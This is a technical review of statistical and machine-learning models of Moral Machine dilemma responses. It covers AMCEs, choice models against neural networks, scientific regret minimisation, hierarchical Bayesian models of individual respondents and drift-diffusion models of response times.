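Awad and colleagues summarised their data with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), a measure from conjoint analysis that does not require a model of how people choose. The AMCE of youth, for example, is the probability that respondents spare young characters minus the probability that they spare old ones, averaged over everything else that varies between dilemmas.

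For age, the AMCE is 0.49, which means that about 74.5% of answers spared the younger group. One group in an age dilemma is always younger than the other, so if respondents spare it with probability p, they spare the older group with probability 1 − p, and the AMCE is the difference, 2p − 1. Of the nine effects, only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer are larger. The two smallest are the preferences for staying on course and for pedestrians over passengers. The team also compared each character type, when alone on its side, with an adult man or woman. Respondents were most inclined to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and least inclined to spare the dog, the criminal and the cat.

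Later papers disagree about how Awad and colleagues estimated these effects. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) says they used logistic regression. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), which reused the original code, calls the method nonparametric. The second description fits the original article better. Awad and colleagues define each effect as a difference between two probabilities, whereas a logistic regression would give the age effect in log-odds, as log(0.745/0.255), or 1.07. They also tested the results by weighting subgroups of dilemmas by their actual proportions in the data instead of the designed ones, a natural check if the estimates are weighted averages of observed shares. The article does use regression to test whether the effects vary with respondents' own characteristics, such as age, income and religion.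 The effects vary little, and none of the demographic groups examined reverses any of the nine preferences.

The site assigned the attributes at random, so comparing shares requires no theory of how people combine them. The order of the effects hardly changed when the team used only first sessions or analysed phone and desktop responses separately. Respondents who opened a dilemma's text description showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, so misread icons probably weakened the estimates.

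Countries differ more than demographic groups do. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of 130 countries and found three broad clusters. The cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan has a much weaker preference for the young than the other two. Japan has the weakest preference for saving more lives, but its AMCE is still 0.374, which corresponds to saving the larger group about 69% of the time.

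AMCEs do not predict what people will choose in a new dilemma that mixes several attributes. Suppose the choice is between a larger, younger group of humans and a single old dog. Starting from 50% and adding half of each effect gives an impossible probability, since three effects the size of the age effect would already bring it to 123.5%. The averages also hide how attributes interact. When one child faces one old adult, the share of Moral Machine answers that save the child runs from 64%, for a boy crossing illegally in the car's path, to 94%, for a girl crossing legally while the car heads for an old woman. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that researchers often take an AMCE near zero to mean that an attribute doesn't matter, when it shows only that the attribute has little effect on average. The attribute could raise the probability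 of being saved in half the dilemmas and lower it in the other half.

### Choice models against a neural network

Agrawal and colleagues fitted three logit models to predict 15,226,477 answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The models differ in how they calculate the value of each group.

The "utilitarian" model adds up the characters, where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on the side and uᵢ is the weight of that type:

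v = Σ uᵢlᵢ

The "deontological" model ignores who the characters are and applies principles, where fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the strength of the principle:

v = Σ λₘfₘ

It has two principles. A side loses value if the car must swerve to save it, and if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The "hybrid" model adds the two formulas together and has 22 weights:

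v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

The names are loose. A utilitarian who counted every life equally would have no use for separate weights for doctors and homeless people.

The comparison model was a neural network with 42 inputs: twenty character counts for the left side, twenty for the right, the side the car was heading for and the crossing signal. It had three hidden layers of 32 units each, for a total of 3,521 parameters. The network received the same information as the hybrid model but could combine it in any way, and could even value a girl on the left differently from a girl on the right. Its objective is non-convex, but this seems to have had little effect on the results, since most of the networks the group tried for their conference paper performed about equally well.

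The table gives the January 2020 manuscript's scores on held-out dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues published the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that April. The four models between the hybrid model and the network are improved versions of the hybrid. The AIC (Akaike information criterion) is divided by the number of answers, and lower is better. At this sample size it is almost exactly twice the average negative log-likelihood, so a model that gave each option a probability of one half would score 1.386.

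| Model | Accuracy | AUC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 0.631 | 1.303 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.779 | 1.161 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 | 1.052 |
| Hybrid with six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 | 1.021 |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 | 1.019 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 | 1.003 |
| With three-way combinations (final) | 76.8% | 0.830 | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 | 0.999 |
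| Empirical ceiling | 80.4% | 0.890 | – |

A model with only character weights predicts 71.9% of answers correctly. Adding the two principles raises accuracy by 3.7 points. The network, which can combine all the inputs freely, adds a further 1.2 points, a small gain that amounts to about 37,000 of the roughly three million held-out answers. A better model that ignores who is answering could improve on the network by at most 3.6 points, and probably less, because the estimated ceiling is too high.

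The network did worse than the choice models on small samples and better on large ones, while the choice models' scores barely changed as the sample grew. In the conference paper, which used 12.5 million answers, the network's score levelled off and passed theirs at somewhat over 100,000 answers. A model with 22 weights can be estimated from few answers, but a network with thousands of parameters fits the noise in a small sample. A laboratory study with a few hundred participants would therefore have favoured the simple model and would not have revealed that it was missing anything.

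The conference paper also tested two cruder baselines. A model with one weight for all characters scored 57.1%, and a model with one weight for humans and another for animals scored 63.0%. Equal weights do badly partly because most of the planned contrasts put the same number of characters on each side. In the same paper, the utilitarian model scored 73.2%, the equivalent of the hybrid scored 76.3%, and the network scored 77.4%, all slightly higher than in the later paper. The two papers used different numbers of answers and coded the characters differently, so half-point differences between their scores mean little.

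### Scientific regret minimisation

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned that the hybrid model lacked. They call the gap between a model's prediction and the observed share for a dilemma the raw residual. The usual way to improve a model is to look at its largest raw residuals, but with hundreds of thousands of dilemmas, these tend to come from dilemmas where the observed share is faulty.

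The hybrid model's largest raw residual was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 answers let four humans die to save a dog and three cats. The model predicted 11.5%, a difference of 88 points. A researcher who trusted the data would start by looking for a reason why people prefer these particular animals. But the network predicted 16.8%, so the hybrid model's error measured against the network was only about five points.

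That is the idea behind scientific regret minimisation. The "regret" in the name is over errors that a model could have avoided, and the procedure goes as follows:

1. Train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on a very large dataset.
2. Fit a simple model that people can interpret.
3. List the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most. These differences are the smoothed residuals.
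4. Read through the list, group similar dilemmas and work out what feature the simple model is missing.
5. Add the feature, refit the simple model and repeat until it predicts about as well as the flexible one.
6. Test the new features in fresh experiments, as the group did with three preregistered ones.

The mathematics says when the network is a better guide than the data. For a given dilemma, let f be the true share, g the simple model's prediction and h the network's. The observed share is y = f + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The average squared raw residual is then:

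E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the error the researcher wants to find, and the second is noise. For the smoothed residual, the network's own error takes the place of the noise:

E[(h − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[2(f − g)(h − f) + (h − f)²]

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the smoothed residuals are the better guide when the extra term is smaller than the noise:

E[2(f − g)(h − f) + (h − f)²] < σ²

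If the network's errors are unrelated to the simple model's, the product averages to zero and the condition becomes E[(h − f)²] < σ². This means the network's predictions must typically be closer to the truth than the observed shares are. The group checked this in a simulation with a known polynomial and added noise. As the dataset grew, the network's error fell below the noise, and beyond that point the smoothed residuals tracked the true errors more closely than the raw ones.

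The inequality is not sufficient in general. If a network makes exactly the same predictions as the simple model (h = g), the left-hand side is −E[(f − g)²], which is below σ², so the condition holds. But every smoothed residual is then zero, so the list is useless. The network has to be accurate where the simple model is wrong, and a researcher can't check this directly because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues treated the condition as met once the network outperformed the choice model.

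The amount of noise also varies greatly between dilemmas. An observed share from 100 answers has a standard error of up to five points, and one from 10,000 answers at most half a point. For dilemmas with thousands of answers, the observed share should usually be more accurate than a model's prediction. In one dilemma between old and young, with 5,758 answers, the observed share was 52.3%, while the hybrid model predicted 63.5% and the network 40.3%. The standard error is about 0.7 points, so unless something corrupted the answers, the network was wrong by about 12 points and the hybrid model, which it was supposed to correct, by about 11.

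Corrupted data seem common enough to matter. Two dilemmas were among those with the largest raw residuals in the later rounds. In one, none of the 1,124 answers was to kill the group on the left, though the network predicted 44%. In the other, 0.1% of 890 answers were, though it predicted 27%. Sampling error cannot explain such gaps. The network may be mainly useful for flagging dilemmas like these, which a filter for suspicious accounts could also remove before fitting.

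### What the residuals revealed

The largest smoothed residuals in the first round came from dilemmas that pitted a human crossing illegally against an animal crossing legally. In the conference paper's example, the car is heading for a pregnant woman, and a cat is on the other side. The woman was saved by 77.9% of respondents. The network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted only 41.1%, because both of its penalties counted against her, one for crossing illegally and one for needing the car to swerve. The next group of errors concerned age.

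The Moral Machine's designers built six contrasts into the dilemmas, including humans against animals and old against young. Agrawal and colleagues added all six as features, so the model could, for example, give a fixed bonus to the human side in a dilemma between humans and animals. Accuracy rose only from 75.6% to 76.0%, but the AIC improved from 1.052 to 1.021, more than half of the way to the network's AIC.

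Group size helps explain why a fixed bonus works. In an additive model, the difference in value between men and dogs is proportional to the number on each side. If the model gives one man a 79% chance of being saved over one dog, it must give four men a chance of over 99% against four dogs. People's choices do not scale this way. With no crossing signal and the car heading for the human, 79% of answers saved one man over one dog. In the 44 dilemmas similar to the corrupted one, with equal groups of various sizes, between 74.5% and 88.7% of answers saved the humans. An additive model therefore has to compromise between fitting small groups and fitting large ones, whereas a fixed bonus can fit both.

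Adding the six contrasts as inputs improved the network's performance on small samples but not on large ones. With enough data, the network had evidently learned the contrasts on its own. They are harder to learn than they may seem, because recognising that two groups differ only in age requires checking all twenty character types at once.

Later rounds added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people and children against adults, and then combinations of each contrast with the crossing signal and the car's direction. Three patterns stood out:

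- **Criminals lose much of the protection that other humans have against animals.** Between 37% and 56% of answers saved a criminal over a dog, depending on the circumstances, compared with 61% to 85% for a homeless person, an old man or an adult man.
- **Respondents penalise children less for crossing illegally when no adult is with them.** With a boy crossing illegally in the car's path and an old man on the other side, 64% saved the boy. When each side also had an adult, the share fell to 52%. With a legal crossing it was 88% either way.
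- **Men and large people do not get the benefit of the doubt.** With a woman on the other side and no crossing signal, only 19% saved a man in the car's path, far below the 39% halfway between the legal and illegal cases. For a woman in the car's path, the share was 51%, close to her halfway point of 50%.

For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues also selected features automatically. They started with the hybrid model's features and all their two-way and three-way interactions, 1,562 in total, and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression with a prior that pulled every weight towards zero. They then dropped every feature whose 95% credible interval included zero and refitted the model, repeating this until no more features dropped out. After 14 rounds, 181 features remained, with an accuracy of 75.8%, an AUC of 0.819 and an AIC of 1.040. The hybrid model with just the six contrasts does better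 on all three measures. The automatic search could not have found those contrasts, because they go far beyond three-way interactions.

The comparison does not fully test scientific regret minimisation, though, because the team used the residuals to identify only two of the contrasts, humans against animals and old against young. They took the other four from the site's published design. They also did not build a rival model from the raw residuals, which would have shown how much the network's guidance helped. They did show that the two lists of dilemmas overlapped at first and diverged in later rounds.

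Step 4 still requires a person to spot what a group of dilemmas has in common. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) automates core parts of the procedure, but the automated version was tested on a different task, so nobody yet knows whether it would find the same moral features.

### Reading the final weights

The final choice model predicts about as well as the network, and Agrawal and colleagues describe it as entirely interpretable. It has 211 weights, made up of the original 22 and nine for each of 21 contrasts. It is less clear what the individual weights mean, because the weight on a character now covers only what the contrasts leave over. A man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, but this doesn't mean that respondents valued them equally, because the human side gets a separate bonus of 1.034 in any dilemma between humans and animals. The model from the automatic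 search has no contrasts and predicts with similar accuracy, but its weights are quite different. It gives a man 0.692 rather than 0.339, and a girl 1.291 rather than 0.466, which is almost three times as much.

The data do not determine some of the weights. Besides the bonus of 1.034 for the human side, the model has a weight of 0.828 for humans in the car's path and −0.207 for animals in the car's path. Raising the bonus by 0.5, lowering the weight for humans in the path by 0.5 and raising the weight for animals in the path by 0.5 would leave every prediction unchanged. If the car is heading for the humans, the first two changes cancel out. If it is heading for the animals, both sides gain 0.5. The published values satisfy 1.034 ≈ 0.828 + 0.207, as they would under a ridge penalty, which the software the team used applies by default. The same relation holds, within rounding, for the other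 contrasts. Readers should therefore interpret the model by comparing its predictions for pairs of dilemmas, not by reading single weights.

### A small transformer

Goel and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, directly on the dilemmas. For each outcome, it receives 23 tokens, one for each character type and circumstance. Each token encodes what it represents, how many there are and which side it is on. The network processes the tokens through two layers of attention, a mechanism that lets every token influence every other, and then computes a final score for the dilemma. It has 104,000 parameters, about thirty times as many as the network that Agrawal and colleagues used.

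A logit model gives complementary probabilities when the two outcomes trade places, but this network did not. Goel and colleagues therefore run each dilemma in both orders and average the results:

p = ½[σ(f(A, B)) + 1 − σ(f(B, A))]

Here f is the network's score in favour of the outcome listed second, σ is the logistic function and p is the probability that a respondent prefers B.

The network predicted 77.1% of answers in 1.7 million held-out dilemmas. Versions with more attention heads and a third layer reached 77.5%, while a version half as wide reached 76.5%. Goel and colleagues kept a smaller version because it was easier to analyse.

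The 77.1% is not directly comparable with the earlier network's 76.8%. Agrawal and colleagues used only dilemmas between pedestrians, while Goel and colleagues mention no such restriction. Their respondents had all completed the optional survey, and their test set contains only "unique scenarios". They did not run a logit model on the same split. If each test dilemma really occurs only once, researchers also can't calculate a meaningful accuracy ceiling from the test set.

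Goel and colleagues don't give a majority-class baseline for the human answers either. Always choosing the first outcome would be right about half the time if the order were random, but it may not be. For one of their tests, they scored each side using weights extracted from the network, and the first outcome had the higher score in 77.7% of dilemmas. If people agree with those scores 77% of the time, whichever side is ahead, they choose the first outcome in 0.777 × 0.77 + 0.223 × 0.23, or about 65%, of cases. The 77.7% is the accuracy of always choosing the first outcome when predicting the extracted scores, so it does not mean that the network does worse than chance on human choices. Averaging over both orders also prevents the network from gaining accuracy by favouring the first outcome.

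A simple moral rule would be a stronger baseline. About two in thirteen dilemmas are about numbers, or roughly 830,000 of the 5.4 million answers in this dataset. Most of these would be unique, and they could fill nearly half of the test set. The rule "save the larger group" should be right in about three-quarters of them, since the AMCE for numbers is larger than the one for age. How much the transformer improves on such rules is unknown.

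Goel and colleagues then examined the network by generating 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimating how much the presence of each character type changed the predicted probability, controlling for group size. A pregnant woman raised it by 0.12 and a baby by 0.11, while a criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06 and a cat by 0.05. These estimates are averages over artificial dilemmas and have the same limits as AMCEs. The old woman ranks slightly below the cat in them, although the cat ranked last of all the characters in the human data.

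Next, they measured which attention heads correlated with particular biases. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals mostly in the second. They suggest that intervening on the relevant head could remove a bias, but their evidence is correlational and they did not try the intervention.

In the most informative test, Goel and colleagues looked for the units that compute the moral score. They extracted a weight for each character from the network, added up the weights on each side and recorded which side had the higher total. The network's own choices agreed with this calculation in 92.1% of 350,000 dilemmas. They then found 45 of the 256 units in one part of the second layer from which they could predict the higher-scoring side with about 95% accuracy. Switching those units off reduced the agreement only from 92.1% to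 90.8%, so the network hardly depends on them. The 92.1% agreement is more striking, because it means that a transformer free to learn any interaction behaves most of the time like the utilitarian choice model.

### Other recent fits

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a thesis, reports a much higher accuracy for an algorithm that learns rules and their exceptions. One pattern it learned is to choose an outcome if the people it saves were crossing legally, even if it saves fewer people. The rules matched 98.4% of held-out choices, but the dataset had only 200 cases, so this is about one mistake in 60 test cases. The dataset described each case by five attributes, such as whether one outcome harms more, fewer or the same number of children. Disagreement between respondents limits any model of this kind to about 80% accuracy on the raw answers, so the 200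 cases must be far more consistent than the data they came from.

Other researchers pool the answers by country. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* fits a separate logit model to each country with at least 1,000 complete dilemmas, and drops any country whose model predicts fewer than half of its training answers correctly. A model that guesses at random would often pass that test, so passing doesn't show that the weights for small countries are reliable. The paper then uses the weights to simulate how countries would vote on 10,000 artificial dilemmas, in which each of the 24 features takes a random value between −1 and 1. Real dilemmas don't include fractional values, such as minus half a doctor, and a feature that rarely decides real cases can decide many of the artificial ones. A country's model could predict its Moral Machine answers well and still give arbitrary votes on the artificial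 dilemmas, because those votes depend on weights that the country's data may hardly constrain.

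## Models of individual Moral Machine respondents

Pooled models can reach at most roughly 80% accuracy, and a model can only exceed that by learning about the individual respondent. It usually has to predict the respondent's next choice from about a dozen of their other answers.

A dozen answers give little information about a respondent's weights. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance. In a logit choice model, an answer adds p(1 − p) to the precision of a weight if the two outcomes differ by one unit of that feature, where p is the probability of the more likely choice. If a respondent's true weight on youth is 1.0, p is 0.73 and each answer adds about 0.2. Five such answers bring the variance down to about 1.0, which still leaves a 95% interval from about −1 to 3. A Moral Machine session has only two planned dilemmas about age, so a model fitted to one respondent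 alone, like those of Noothigattu and colleagues, has very noisy weights.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling reduces this noise by combining a person's own answers with evidence about the group. Suppose that the weight on youth has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25 across a group, and that one member's own answers point to a weight of 3.0 with a variance of 1.0. If both distributions are normal, the best combined estimate weights each number by its precision:

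(1.0/0.25 + 3.0/1.0) / (1/0.25 + 1/1.0) = 7/5 = 1.4

The group mean counts four times as much as the person's own estimate because its variance is a quarter as large. Without pooling, the weight would stay at 3.0, and the model would predict that this person saves the younger of two characters 95% of the time. With complete pooling, everyone would get the group's weight of 1.0, and the prediction would be 73%, compared with 80% under partial pooling.

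The combined estimate is closer to the person's own estimate when that estimate is more precise or when members of the group differ more. If the person had answered enough questions to reduce the variance of their own estimate to 0.25, the combined estimate would be 2.0. If the group's variance were much larger, at 4, the person's original answers would give a combined estimate of 2.6. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the group's mean and variance from everyone's answers, so the data determine how strongly individual estimates are pulled towards the mean.

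The model can also use a person's answers about one feature to estimate their weight on another. Suppose people who value babies highly tend to value pregnant women highly too, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two weights and equal variances. If someone's answers raise their estimated weight on babies by 0.4, the model raises their estimated weight on pregnant women by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, even if they have never seen a dilemma with a pregnant woman in it.

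### The hierarchical model

Kim and colleagues applied this idea to the Moral Machine, drawing on a theory that people acquire abstract moral principles by observing others. Their model first compresses Θ, the list of 24 counts that describes an outcome, into counts of 18 abstract features such as "young", "doctor" or "non-human". A matrix A of ones and zeros does the conversion:

F(Θ) = AΘ

Saving a female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor". An answer about a male doctor therefore also provides information about female doctors, which helps when a respondent has seen only one of the two. Circumstances are also counts. If three pedestrians are crossing on red, the entry for crossing illegally is 3, so the penalty grows with the size of the group.

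Each respondent i has a list wᵢ of 18 weights, which Kim and colleagues call moral principles. The value of an outcome is wᵢ·F(Θ), and choices follow the usual logit rule. The weights come from a multivariate normal distribution for the respondent's group g:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

The mean w^g represents the norm of the group, which could be a country, a culture or a region. The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ^g measures how much members differ in the weight they give each feature, and the other entries show which weights rise and fall together.

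The group's own parameters need priors as well:

w^g ~ Normal(0, Σ^g)

Σ^g ~ LKJ(η = 2)

The LKJ distribution, named after Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, is strictly a distribution over correlation matrices. At η = 1 all correlation matrices are equally likely, and larger values of η make weaker correlations more likely. The number of features affects the prior more than η does here. With 18 features, each correlation has a prior standard deviation of about 0.22 at η = 2 and 0.23 at η = 1. A correlation of 0.8, as in the example above, is therefore very unlikely under the prior, and a small group of respondents will rarely provide enough evidence to establish it.

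Because the prior on the group mean uses the same covariance matrix as the individual weights, the model will overestimate how much people differ when they agree strongly, and in small groups it will pool them too little. Suppose everyone in a group puts a weight close to 2.0 on human life, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. The group mean is then ten standard deviations from zero, which is almost impossible under the prior unless the variance is larger. With the individual weights fixed at their true values, and ignoring any separate prior on the variances, the most probable standard deviation would be about 0.9 for a group of four and 0.27 for a group of 128.

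As an illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen Danish respondents. The model has more unknowns than there are answers, with 1,782 individual weights, 18 group means, 18 variances and 153 correlations. It can be fitted only because the group distribution and the priors tightly constrain the individual weights. Each respondent's inferred profile therefore largely describes Danes in general, adjusted by that person's 13 answers.

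### What the three baselines show

Kim and colleagues tested the models' predictions using the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly selected respondents. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 respondents, fitted each model to everyone's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared the hierarchical model with three baselines that each omit part of it.

| Model | Description of outcomes | Weights | Do other people's answers help? |
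|---|---|---|---|
| Character baseline | 24 characters and circumstances | Same for everyone | Yes |
| Feature baseline | 18 abstract features | Same for everyone | Yes |
| Separate-person baseline | 18 abstract features | Different for each person | No |
| Hierarchical model | 18 abstract features | Different for each person | Yes, through the group distribution |

The hierarchical model and the two baselines with common weights improved steadily as the sample grew. The separate-person baseline stayed flat because it fits each respondent separately. Kim and colleagues plotted the accuracies but did not give numerical values in the text. They attribute the margin between the character and feature baselines to abstraction, the hierarchical model's margin over the feature baseline to individual weights, and its margin over the separate-person baseline to the group hierarchy.

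The gain from abstraction can only be a small-sample effect. Any set of feature weights can be rewritten as character weights by giving each character the sum of the weights on its features, so the character baseline can make every prediction the feature baseline can, and with enough answers it would do at least as well. The largest sample had 1,024 training answers, few enough to give a model with fewer weights an advantage. The gain is therefore not evidence that people think in terms of "old" and "female" rather than about old women in particular.

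The other two margins each combine several changes. The hierarchical model adds individual weights and correlations to the feature baseline, and a learned mean, learned variances and correlations to the separate-person baseline. Kim and colleagues did not include a hierarchical model without correlations, which would have shown whether the correlations contribute anything.

The test also drew respondents from the whole site and treated each sample as one group. The "group norm" in these runs is therefore the average of a small random sample of Moral Machine visitors, so the test does not show whether grouping people by country or culture improves predictions. The smallest samples are also noisy, since four people supply only 20 test answers. An accuracy near 75% has a standard error of almost ten percentage points at that size, so any comparison depends on averaging over many draws.

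A harder comparison would be with a pooled model fitted to millions of answers. Such a model estimates the average weights almost exactly, and only the respondent's own eight answers could improve its predictions. In a planned session, an average of 1.2 of those eight answers are about age. If the group's weights on age have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25, those answers reduce the uncertainty about a person's weight by about 6% when there is one character on each side. If the variance is 1.0, the reduction is closer to 20%. A test on small samples shows little about how far such gains could raise accuracy above the best a pooled model can achieve.

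### A neural network on simulated populations

Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, questioned the assumption that moral weights follow a normal distribution. They created artificial populations with known individual weights, then compared a neural network with the hierarchical model on the populations' simulated choices.

In one population, the weights were normally distributed, with a mean and covariance based loosely on the Danish results. Five others used weights drawn from this population, each passed through a formula that skews its distribution to one side. A shape parameter κ controls the skew, and the average size of κ ranged from 0.5 in the mildest population to 2.5 in the most extreme. Each population had 3,000 simulated people, of whom 1,000 formed the test set. Each person answered 13 random dilemmas with up to five characters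 on each side, and three-quarters of the dilemmas had equal numbers on both sides. The simulated people chose by the same logistic rule that Kim and colleagues use.

Wiedeman and colleagues tested four ways of predicting the choices:

- A neural network, trained on eight answers each from up to 2,000 people, made the same prediction for everyone facing a dilemma.
- A Bayesian model used the respondent's own answers and received the population's specified mean and covariance, but always assumed a normal distribution.
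- A maximum likelihood model used only the respondent's own answers.
- A reference model used each person's true weights, so only the randomness of the choices limited its accuracy.

The network was more accurate than the Bayesian model on the skewed populations. Its accuracy rose with the skew, while the maximum likelihood model's hardly changed. The Bayesian model was more accurate than the maximum likelihood model in every population, so even a wrong assumption about the group gave better predictions than no assumption. The sizes of these gaps appear only in charts. In a second version, where simulated people always chose the higher-valued outcome, the reference model scored 100% and the differences between populations generally grew. The pattern also held for an abstract dilemma with 16 arbitrary features.

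The network had the best results despite having no information about individuals. Wiedeman and colleagues tried fine-tuning it on eight answers from each test respondent, but dropped this because it had no significant effect. That seems surprising in populations built to have individual differences, but the skewing made most people very similar. The formula preserves each weight's variance, but at high skew most of that variance comes from a few extreme people. For a weight with κ = 2, the middle half of the population spans only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 1.35 in a normal distribution, so nearly everyone has nearly the same weight. κ was far higher for some features, such as 4.59 for "young" in the most skewed population, where the 3,000 simulated people would be practically identical on that feature.

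A model that ignores individuals should do well in such a population, and the Bayesian model makes the wrong assumption about how much people vary. In the earlier example, it would raise its estimate of someone's weight from 1.0 to 1.4 after a few noisy answers, even though the typical person's weight is still close to 1.0. Wiedeman and colleagues give a related explanation for the network's rising accuracy, which is that the skewed populations are more predictable because a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance.

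For the skewed populations, the Bayesian model assumed the wrong distribution shape and was also given the wrong correlations. Wiedeman and colleagues state that the formula preserves the covariance, but skewing each weight separately changes the correlations. Two weights with a correlation of 0.8 and κ = 2 end up with a correlation of 0.44 if they are skewed in the same direction, and about 0.02 if they are skewed in opposite directions.

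Simulation suits this kind of stress test because the experimenter can change one assumption, knows the right answer and can calculate the best possible score. The results show that a hierarchical model can perform worse than a pooled network if its assumed group distribution is badly wrong. They don't show that real moral weights are skewed in this way. They also don't support the paper's broader conclusion that the network needs no assumptions about how people decide, because every simulated person decided by adding up weighted features and applying logistic noise. If real people follow rules, or stop counting lives above a certain number, both models might fail in ways that these simulated populations can't reveal.

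### Changing the priors on real data

A heavier-tailed group distribution would handle occasional extreme respondents more directly than a neural network. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, tried this and several other priors on data from a German driving simulator experiment. The 201 participants who completed the experiment each faced 24 test scenarios, in which they had to steer into one of two lanes, each containing some combination of men, boys, old men and other figures. The hierarchical model predicted 82% of held-out choices and did better than both a model with common weights and one that valued every feature equally.

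Sivill improved on the priors of Kim and colleagues with several changes. Setting η to 1, which allows stronger correlations, gave the best accuracy among the values tried. Accuracy rose again when Sivill replaced a narrow normal prior on the standard deviations with a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows much larger differences between people. A Student-t distribution for the weights, which allows for more extreme individuals, helped on some splits of the data but made the results less consistent when combined with the other changes. The results therefore depend on which priors a researcher chooses.

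The highest accuracy, 85.5%, came from adding each participant's stated beliefs to the model. Participants had rated their agreement with general statements, such as that protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. Sivill moved the centre of each person's prior halfway from the group mean towards these beliefs. But participants gave the ratings after driving, so some may have adjusted their stated principles to match what they had just done. The improvement also varied considerably across splits.

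The model did not transfer easily to other dilemmas. Sivill applied it to twenty varied scenarios, from coma patients to bear attacks, which have no common cast of characters to build a feature matrix from. Accuracy rose as Sivill added features, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven features, the fitting procedure did not converge. The 18 features in the original model work partly because the Moral Machine's designers had already varied the characters in those respects.

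### Certainty and response time

The Moral Machine also records how long people take to answer. *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* (Kim, 2018) uses these response times, along with abstract features and the group distribution, to infer a person's values from few answers.

In their conference paper, Kim and colleagues first tested whether response times were related to the model's predictions. They used 22,451 judgements by 1,727 respondents in the United States and removed any that took over 120 seconds, since people could leave the site open and come back later. For each judgement they calculated the model's certainty, defined as |p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of swerving. Respondents answered faster on average when certainty was higher. The model had learned only from choices, so this relationship is some evidence that people find a decision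 hard when the difference in fitted value is small.

It is weaker evidence for the hierarchical model in particular. A pooled model would also give probabilities near one half to dilemmas that divide the public, and most people may answer those slowly. Reading time could also contribute if dilemmas with many characters tend to have less obvious answers. Comparing models would be more informative. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur* with nearly four million response times from psychology experiments. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned to predict a participant's next response from earlier ones. A regression on the uncertainty of its predictions explained more of the variation in response times (R² = 0.58) than regressions based on the original language model (0.40) or specialised cognitive models (0.38). These figures include differences between participants in general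 speed, so the ranking is more meaningful than the values.

### The drift-diffusion model

To learn from response times, a model needs an account of how a decision unfolds. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The running total starts at zero. It drifts at an average rate v, the difference in value between the outcomes, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A if the total reaches +b first and B if it reaches −b first. The probability of choosing A and the average decision time are:

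P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

average time = b × (P(A) − P(B)) / v

The table gives some examples, with time in arbitrary units.

| Drift v | Boundary b | Probability of A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.05 |

With the boundary at 1, stronger preferences lead to faster and more consistent choices, the pattern Kim and colleagues found. The bottom row describes a more cautious person with weaker preferences, who chooses A as often as the person in the second row but takes four times as long. Researchers can't tell these two people apart from their choices alone. If they ignore the times, they are left with the formula for P(A), which is an ordinary logit choice model whose weights include the factor 2b, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also notes.

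Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, combined this process with the abstract features. In their factor drift-diffusion model, the drift is a weighted sum of moral factors, so each person's weights determine both what they choose and how quickly. They fitted it to 6,500 decisions, 13 from each of 500 Moral Machine respondents. The published account, a one-page abstract, reports that the model successfully predicted choices and response times and separately inferred "different sources of uncertainty", but it gives no scores and does not name the sources.

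A drift-diffusion model could attribute a Moral Machine respondent's inconsistent answers to a small drift, because the outcomes seem almost equally good, or to a low boundary, because the person wants little evidence before answering. Many versions also include a starting point closer to one option and a fixed time for reading the question and clicking. *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision caution* (Andrejević, White and colleagues, 2022) used a model of this type to separate several reasons for caution in moral judgement. A respondent who answers quickly but inconsistently may have a low boundary and quite definite values, whereas one who answers slowly and inconsistently probably finds the outcomes hard to compare.

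It is less clear whether the factor drift-diffusion model predicts choices better than the purely value-based model. With the same weights and a fixed boundary, the two models make identical predictions about choices, so any gain must come from estimating the weights more accurately. Testing this would mean fitting both models to the same eight answers, one with response times and one without, and comparing their predictions for the other five. The abstract reports no such comparison.

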